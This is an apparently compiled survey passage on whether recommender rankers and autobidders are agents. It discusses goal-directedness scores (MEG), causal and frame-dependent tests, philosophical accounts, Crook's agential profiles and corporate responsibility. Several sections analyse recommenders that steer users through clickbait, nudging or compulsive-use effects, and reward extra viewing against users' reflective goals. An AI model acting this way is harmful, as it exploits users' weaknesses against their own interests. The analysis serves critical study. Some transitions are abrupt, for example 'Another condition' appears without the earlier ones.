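MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two labels with a score. They imagine a chooser that favours the options that are better for a given goal, and adjust how strongly it does so until it predicts the real system as well as possible. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the chooser's advantage over random guessing. For a single choice,

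MEG = highest average of [log(predicted probability of the actual choice) − log(1 ÷ number of options)].

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

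Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. In one grid experiment, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was any of three squares, because more policies would reach the larger goal. Likewise, if a user clicks almost everything, a high click rate is weak evidence that the ranker is aiming for clicks.

In the two-visit example, a ranker that always shows X on the first visit has a MEG score of 0.69 for the goal of immediate clicks. It also scores 0.69 for total clicks over both visits, although Y would have earned more. This happens because MEG gives the same score for consistently avoiding a goal as for pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest a version that gives avoidance a negative score.

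More varied users would also separate the two goals. Suppose half the users are as before, while the other half click Y only 20% of the time, with no after-effect. Always showing X now loses 0.3 total clicks per user in the first half and gains 0.3 per user in the second. Assuming that the ranker pursues or avoids total clicks then predicts its choices no better than a coin toss, so the score for total clicks falls to zero, while the score for immediate clicks stays at 0.69. An auditor should therefore look for users for whom short-run and long-run goals conflict, and compare them with users for whom they don't.

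MacDermott and colleagues give a content recommender as their example of a system whose goal is unknown. Someone may suspect that it is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. In that case, the method searches over many possible goals and reports the highest score. If the recommender affects later clicks only by changing users' preferences, its score for preferences must be at least as high as its score for later clicks, so an auditor could measure preferences now instead of waiting for the clicks.

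The auditor would still have to try other rankings on users, because MEG can't be computed from observation alone. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any ranker without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the lists it produces, and a ranker aimed at something nobody measured may get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of a goal that a set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of evidence rather than proof that there is no goal.

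### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every such test depends on choices the analyst makes beforehand. They start from four conditions for agency. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions to pursue that goal. The analyst makes one choice for each condition, and the four choices together form a reference frame.

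An analyst could draw a ranker's boundary around the model alone, the model and its training, or the whole company. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causes the analyst includes. Attributing a goal requires some principle that rules out trivial goals, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that goal. A frozen ranker that responds to a user's history is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule that produces the output counts.

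Abel and colleagues offer no formula and leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work. To apply their account to a live ranker, an auditor would have to state the four choices and then measure whatever those choices make relevant. Two auditors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the ranker is an agent.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead. Answers that depend on an auditor's choices need not be arbitrary, though. Once the auditor has fixed the system's boundary and decided what counts as adaptation, they can test whether swapping users' second visits changes the retrained ranker's choices for new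 users.

### Evolution, markets and other doubtful cases

The causal definition may be too broad. A species can evolve warmer fur in a colder climate, and natural selection would stop favouring that fur if it had no effect on survival. Evolution therefore passes the check that the simple autobidder fails, which many people would find odd.

*agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that adaptation comes in degrees, using Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. In these terms, a ranker that retrains on its log adapts by experience, while a company that keeps the best of several versions adapts in a way closer to evolution. This answers the objection by making "agent" a weaker claim, since someone who calls a ranker an agent in this sense still has to say how it adapts and to what.

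Markets are another doubtful case, because bids and prices respond when a reserve price changes. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribe agency to a group when it makes sense to view the group's joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. That would exclude many markets. Three autobidders whose multipliers circle endlessly each have a target, but no obvious shared goal predicts the circling. The two Q-learning programs that learned to bid low are harder to classify. A shared goal of high profits predicts low bids, but it predicts their level less well, because a cartel would have bid the minimum of $0.05 and the programs averaged $0.24.

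The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a "critic" that estimates the reward from each action and an "actor" that uses those estimates to choose actions. In a detailed model these are two agents, and in a coarser one they are a single agent that acts to influence its surroundings. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent can hide this influence. The same could happen with a click predictor and the formula that sorts its predictions. The predictor is optimized only for accuracy and the formula only sorts by score, but together they select posts for clicks.

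### Which variables, and whose adaptation?

The causal test also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the goal. If the analyst omits the blueprint, making the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the analyst omits accuracy, the thermometer itself becomes the goal. They call these results reasonable, since each describes the same process from a different viewpoint. But the choice of variables could matter in practice for a ranker. If an auditor records clicks but not the subscription revenue that the operator really wants, the test may identify clicks as the final goal.

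MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal test finds an agent in the mouse example only if the analyst has already labelled some variables as mechanisms, and that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their treatment of the bandit offers a partial answer, which is to look at many rounds and see what carries over from one to the next. For a feed, a lasting change in how users respond would be a change of mechanism, while one accidental click would not. But the analyst still has to choose the length of a round, and whether a frozen model's use of history counts as adaptation depends on that choice.

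Kenton and colleagues also assume that agents respond optimally to every change, which no real ranker does. A ranker with a goal may still fail to respond because it has too little data. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), says that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract.

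Another objection is that the test attributes the deployed model's observed behavior to its training. Kenton and colleagues accept this and consider it an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Their reply is more convincing for rankers than for thermostats, because a ranker's training may run every night as part of the service people use, whereas a thermostat's designers finished their work long ago.

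The test is less convincing if the system is defined to include its staff. Engineers would redesign almost any product if its effects changed, so a feed, a thermostat and a doorbell would all pass. An operator could learn more by running the experiment twice, once with the engineers free to change the system and once with only the automatic training running. Any adaptation in the second run would come from the software.

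## Philosophical arguments for and against calling these systems agents

An auditor using the formal tests still has to decide where a system ends and which changes count as adaptation. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal is enough to make a system an agent. Some also require a certain kind of learning, some a stake in the system's own survival, and some the ability to act for reasons.

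### Recommenders that steer their users

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, argue directly for calling recommenders agents. They define an intelligent software agent as any program that we can describe as having a model of its environment, using the model to achieve its goals, and updating the model with what it learns. For a recommender, the environment is the user, whose clicks reward the program and improve its model.

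Burr and colleagues describe each choice with standard decision theory:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of an outcome × utility of that outcome).

In a click ranker, the predicted click-through rate (CTR) supplies the probability and the operator's scoring formula supplies the utility. Users also make choices based on their own beliefs and utilities, and their utilities may conflict with the operator's. Suppose 6% of readers click the headline of a useful guide and each gains 3 units of benefit, while 9% click a misleading headline and each loses 1 unit. A program that counts every click as 1 shows the misleading headline, because 0.09 is more than 0.06. The average reader then loses 0.09 units instead of gaining 0.18.

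Burr and colleagues then sort the kinds of influence by the part of the user's decision that each one changes:

| Kind of influence | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The actions open to the user | A promotional video that the user can't skip |
| Deception | Beliefs about what an option will bring | Clickbait |
| Trading | The options on offer, so that both sides gain | A shop that earns money by finding the user a good deal |
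| Nudging | How the options appear, to exploit habits and mental shortcuts | An option selected in advance |
| Second-order effects | The user's lasting beliefs or tastes | Compulsive use after long exposure |

They point out that some nudging is unavoidable, since every list has an order, and that a nudge can help the user, as when a fitness tracker suggests going to bed. They describe second-order effects as unintended results of pursuing short-term rewards.

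Burr and colleagues cite experiments by Matz and colleagues (2017) as evidence that software can steer people. In these experiments, messages matched to people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Burr and colleagues say that this technique can "significantly control" behaviour, but "control" is too strong. If 1% of people click an ordinary ad, a 40% increase raises that to 1.4%, so 986 people in 1,000 still don't click.

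This framework is a good way to sort a ranker's effects on users, but it can't determine whether the ranker is an agent. The definition requires only that a certain description fit the system, much like the intentional stance. A spam filter that learns from users' corrections also has a model, a goal and a way of updating, but few people would call it an agent.

### Learning from what happens next

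Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tries to explain why systems trained by reinforcement learning seem to be agents while spam filters don't. He discusses minimal agency, the least that something needs to count as an agent, so he leaves aside human abilities such as reflecting on one's motives.

Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. Dretske would count this pecking as an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would meet the same conditions even though it pursues no goal, because it learns to output "panda" when it is in an internal state that occurs in response to pictures of pandas.

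Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. The learning process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and work towards more reward over a whole series of interactions.

Q-learning meets this condition by passing credit for a reward back to the choices that led to it. In the earlier example, users click item Z only 40% of the time, but seeing it raises item X's click rate on the next visit from 50% to 90%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner's estimated value for showing Z first rises to 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.21, compared with 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 for showing X first. The learner therefore comes to show Z first because doing so makes a later click on X more likely.

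An ordinary click predictor credits that later click to X alone, so it fails Butlin's test. One objection is that a ranker's choices change what users do later, whereas AlexNet's labels have no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin's answer is that such effects don't help if the learning method ignores them. The ranker that averages item Y's clicks over first and later visits is a harder case, because Y's after-effect does influence its choices. But its training isn't designed to increase clicks over both visits, so it probably fails too.

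Butlin says that bandit learners aren't generally agents either, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. This is debatable for a ranker that explores, because it gives up a likely click now to collect data that will improve its later choices. That looks instrumental, although exploring changes the ranker's information and not the user. The Q-learning programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions resemble bandits despite their name. They kept one estimate per bid and no record of the situation, so the expected future profit added the same amount whichever bid they chose.

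YouTube's ranking system probably qualifies as an agent by Butlin's standard, because it learns to estimate the reward that follows a click. X's published ranker does not qualify. A recommender that meets the standard remains an agent after its operator stops training it, because its choices still result from the kind of learning the standard requires. Under the causal definition, that recommender would count as an agent only together with its training process.

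Butlin's emphasis on history oddly implies that when two models produce identical feeds, only one of them may be an agent. For example, an operator might use supervised learning to train a smaller, faster model to copy a farsighted recommender's choices. Butlin would call only the original an agent. He accepts this because he thinks an output is an action only if it has the right kind of cause. His distinction helps explain how a feed came about, but it isn't needed to predict tomorrow's feed.

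### Agents with something at stake

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, require much more of an agent. It must define its own boundary (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity by its own norms (normativity).

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs the membrane around it, it drives its own movement, and it dies if it fails to feed itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease aren't actions, because they follow no norm, even though the person's own body produces them. A kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it, because the mother provides the warmth, although warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own norms.

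In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes that keep one another going, and it adjusts its interactions with the outside world in ways that help maintain the network. Living things meet this definition, but an agent doesn't strictly have to be alive, since they allow that social habits, for example, might form such a network.

A ranker comes closest to meeting the criterion of interactional asymmetry, because it actively changes what users see. It fails on individuality, since engineers decide whether "the ranker" includes the retrieval stage, the log or the ad auction. It also fails on normativity. If a bug reversed the sort order and everyone saw the posts they liked least, the operator would lose money, but the ranker would keep running as before.

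Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to act in ways that help maintain itself. A click ranker does not seem to meet this requirement, because its training fits it to last month's clicks in the same way whether or not the operator plans to shut it down. A ranker might still seem to have something at stake, because operators replace rankers that lose clicks. The feed, the clicks and the retraining also depend on one another, since predictions go out of date without new clicks.

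The argument for the individuality condition, which requires an agent to define itself, is weak. The argument is that if an observer gives the agent its identity, then the observer needs an identity too, and so on forever. This shows that some agents must define themselves, but not that every agent must. For a ranking system, the chain could end with the engineers who drew its boundary, since they are living things that define themselves.

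The normativity condition has stronger support. Planets can't fail to obey gravity, so an account of agency has to explain what makes failure possible. A ranker's operator sets the standard for its failure. Butlin would dispute that this disqualifies a system from being an agent, because he holds that learning can give a system goals, much as natural selection gives a heart its function. On his view, a farsighted recommender that loses clicks fails at its own goal, even though someone else chose its reward.

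The condition that a system have a stake in its own survival seems relevant to whether things can go well or badly for the ranker itself. But it is a poor guide to a ranker's effects on users, because a system can push people towards posts they regret reading without having such a stake.

### Intentions and reasons

Many philosophers explain agency in terms of intentional action. The standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is that actions come from mental states, such as a desire for something and a belief about how to get it.

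Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that some artificial systems come close to acting for reasons, and that we can reasonably describe a system this way if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. A recommender would fit if it chose to show Z today because it predicted that this would bring a click on X tomorrow.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that philosophers often mean more than this. He suggests that acting for reasons may require a system to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them. The published designs of X's and YouTube's rankers include nothing that does this. X's ranker keeps its predictions separate from the weights that set the value of each action, which faintly resembles the division between beliefs and desires, but only the company's staff can consider whether those weights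 are good.

Requiring reflection for any agency at all is too strict, because it would probably exclude babies and most animals. According to the encyclopedia entry, beings incapable of intentional action still seem capable of genuine agency. Pacherie (2026) adds in *Agency* that theories built on intentional action have trouble describing simpler kinds of agency. Requiring reflection makes more sense for blame, since it is hard to blame something for ignoring reasons it could never have considered.

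### Scoring agency by degrees

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook gives each system an "agential profile", a set of rough scores on eight dimensions, rather than classifying it as an agent or a non-agent. His example is a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to increase watch time.

This recommender scores high on goal-directedness and on structural coherence, because training adjusts all its parts towards one objective. It scores fairly well on learning and flexibility. It scores low to moderate on temporal coherence (coordinating earlier actions with later ones) and on autonomy, since it acts only when a user prompts it. It scores very low on embodiment and on reflexivity (the capacity to reflect on one's own goals).

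Some of these scores are debatable. Crook gives the recommender a lower score on temporal coherence partly because it has no memory, but many recommenders take a user's viewing history as input, which partly substitutes for memory. A myopic click ranker would score lower than his example because it doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations.

Crook argues that this uneven profile is itself a danger, because users who don't notice an agent won't be on their guard. People recognise an agent mainly by its body, self-propelled movement, consistency over time and evident goals, so a runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another route. A recommender gives few of these signs, but its learning and flexibility can make it hard to deal with. It may also be adversarial, which for Crook means that it behaves as if maximising a measure that depends on users acting against goals they have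 chosen on reflection.

### Does digital addiction fit?

Crook's example of such harm is digital addiction, the habitual overuse of apps and websites. He gives four conditions that a case must meet before a system's profile helps explain the harm, and the evidence for each condition is weaker than for the one before it.

Another condition is that acting against their own goals harms people. Many users report spending more time on these services than they would like, which is some evidence that the condition is met. Crook also cites a correlation between excessive use and poor mental health, but this may be because unhappy people watch more.

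The system must also perform better when users act against their own goals. Suppose someone plans to watch for 30 minutes and watches for 50. A recommender trained on watch time is rewarded for all 50 minutes, including the 30 the person wanted, so it is adversarial only with respect to the extra 20. A recommender that optimised satisfaction itself would be rewarded less for producing extra viewing.

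The harm must depend on the system's agent-like properties. Crook cites a 2018 finding by Hasan and colleagues that using recommender systems increases excessive use of video sites. But autoplay and endless scrolling might keep people watching even a fixed list of popular videos. An operator could test this by giving some users such a list and leaving the rest of the app unchanged.

Finally, the harm must depend on people's failure to recognise the system as an agent. Crook calls this the most contentious condition and his evidence for it "merely suggestive". He cites experiments in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, but these fall far short of showing that recognition would prevent overuse. People who know that a casino designs its slot machines to keep them playing can still play too long.

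A randomised test could separate the effect of recognition from that of an ordinary warning. One group would see a notice saying that a learning system chooses videos to keep them watching, another would see only a reminder of the time, and a third would see neither. If people in the first group exceeded their planned viewing time less often than those in the second, that would support Crook's argument. Without such evidence, digital addiction illustrates but doesn't confirm his argument or his tentative proposal that the law could require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agent-like system.

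### Dung's five dimensions

Dung uses five dimensions. Goal-directedness and autonomy resemble Crook's. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person in between, planning includes a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and intentionality is acting for reasons in the demanding sense. Dung doesn't rate ranking or bidding systems, but his descriptions suggest roughly these results:

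| Dimension | Click ranker | Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Simple autobidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal, or higher if it searches ahead | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Low, because it waits for a user | Low, for the same reason | Low, because it follows its designers' rule |
| Efficacy | Low, because users must act on its suggestions | Low, though autoplay raises it | Higher, because it spends money without approval for each bid |
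| Planning | None | Some, within its horizon | None that it has learned |
| Intentionality | None | None | None |

Efficacy captures a difference that Crook's list does not treat separately. An autobidder is a much simpler program than a video recommender, but it can spend an advertiser's budget while no one is monitoring it. A small product change could also alter the autonomy scores. For example, a recommender that decides when to send notifications can start an interaction instead of waiting for the user to open the app.

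### The company as the agent

Unlike a ranker, the company that runs it can adopt a goal, give reasons for it and later reject it, and may go bankrupt if it fails. *Group agency* is the idea that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. *From Legal Fiction to Collective Agency* names the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit among those who defend a strong version of this idea, based on collective rationality, shared purposes and group decision-making.

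A group's decision can differ from its members' views. Suppose three managers agree to raise the weight on replies only if the change will increase use and won't make people angrier.

| Manager | Will it increase use? | Will it avoid making people angrier? | Raise the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three managers answer yes to each question, but two of the three oppose raising the weight. If the company votes on the questions and follows its own rule, it will raise the weight even though most of its managers oppose doing so. The decision depends on the company's procedure, and nobody can infer it from the managers' separate opinions alone.

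Software could be part of such a group. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford held a workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, that addressed whether AI systems could be members of group agents. There is some case for counting a ranker as a member, because the company acts on its output without reviewing each feed. But unlike a committee member, a ranker can't object to a proposal, so it seems closer to a tool with delegated powers.

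Treating the company and its software as one system makes the most difference for long-run goals. A company that uses long A/B tests to choose between rankers can select for return visits even if every ranker is myopic. The company and its software together might therefore meet Butlin's condition even though the ranker alone fails it.

### What the label changes

Calling a ranking system an agent can lead people to predict behavior that it won't show. X's ranker lowers a post's score if it predicts that the viewer will report the post. An agent that wanted high scores might look for ways to make users stop reporting posts. The published ranker is myopic, so it only moves such posts down. The learner's time horizon and training signal are better guides to its behavior than the label "agent".

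Thinking of a system as an agent can help engineers design it, because it prompts them to ask what the system could gain by influencing users. Burr and colleagues note that a ranker trained on clicks learns what makes people click without learning why, so it may exploit a weakness when its designers meant it to meet a need. They also note that a search engine succeeds when the user finds a link and leaves, while an early exit normally counts as a failure for a social network. Engineers who treat the ranker as a neutral sorting tool may check only whether its predictions are accurate and overlook the choice of what to predict.

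Calling these systems agents could do the most harm when people assign responsibility. List has argued that treating AI systems as intentional agents creates "responsibility gaps", in which a system causes harm and no person is clearly to blame. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers liability for what it does. The paper objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, and that a transfer of liability can plausibly fill the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

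*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defends holding certain organised groups responsible in a way that doesn't reduce to the responsibility of their members. There are usually grounds for holding the company behind a commercial feed responsible, because it chooses the objective, runs the tests and can switch the ranker off. Nobody has to decide whether the ranker is an agent before holding the company to account.

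Saying that an algorithm "wants" people angry can hide those choices. Leaving aside reports, the argumentative post in the first scoring example beat the calmer one by 0.17 to 0.10. If the operator cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, the calmer post would win by 0.06 to 0.05, even though the model and all its predictions would stay the same. People at the company choose that weight, and in this example any value below 1.5 puts the calmer post first.

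Calling the ranker a mere tool can mislead in the opposite direction, because the staff who chose the weight on replies didn't choose which posts would benefit from it. It is more accurate to say that the company put a high value on replies and the model learned from users' behaviour that angry posts get them, a result that may have surprised the staff.
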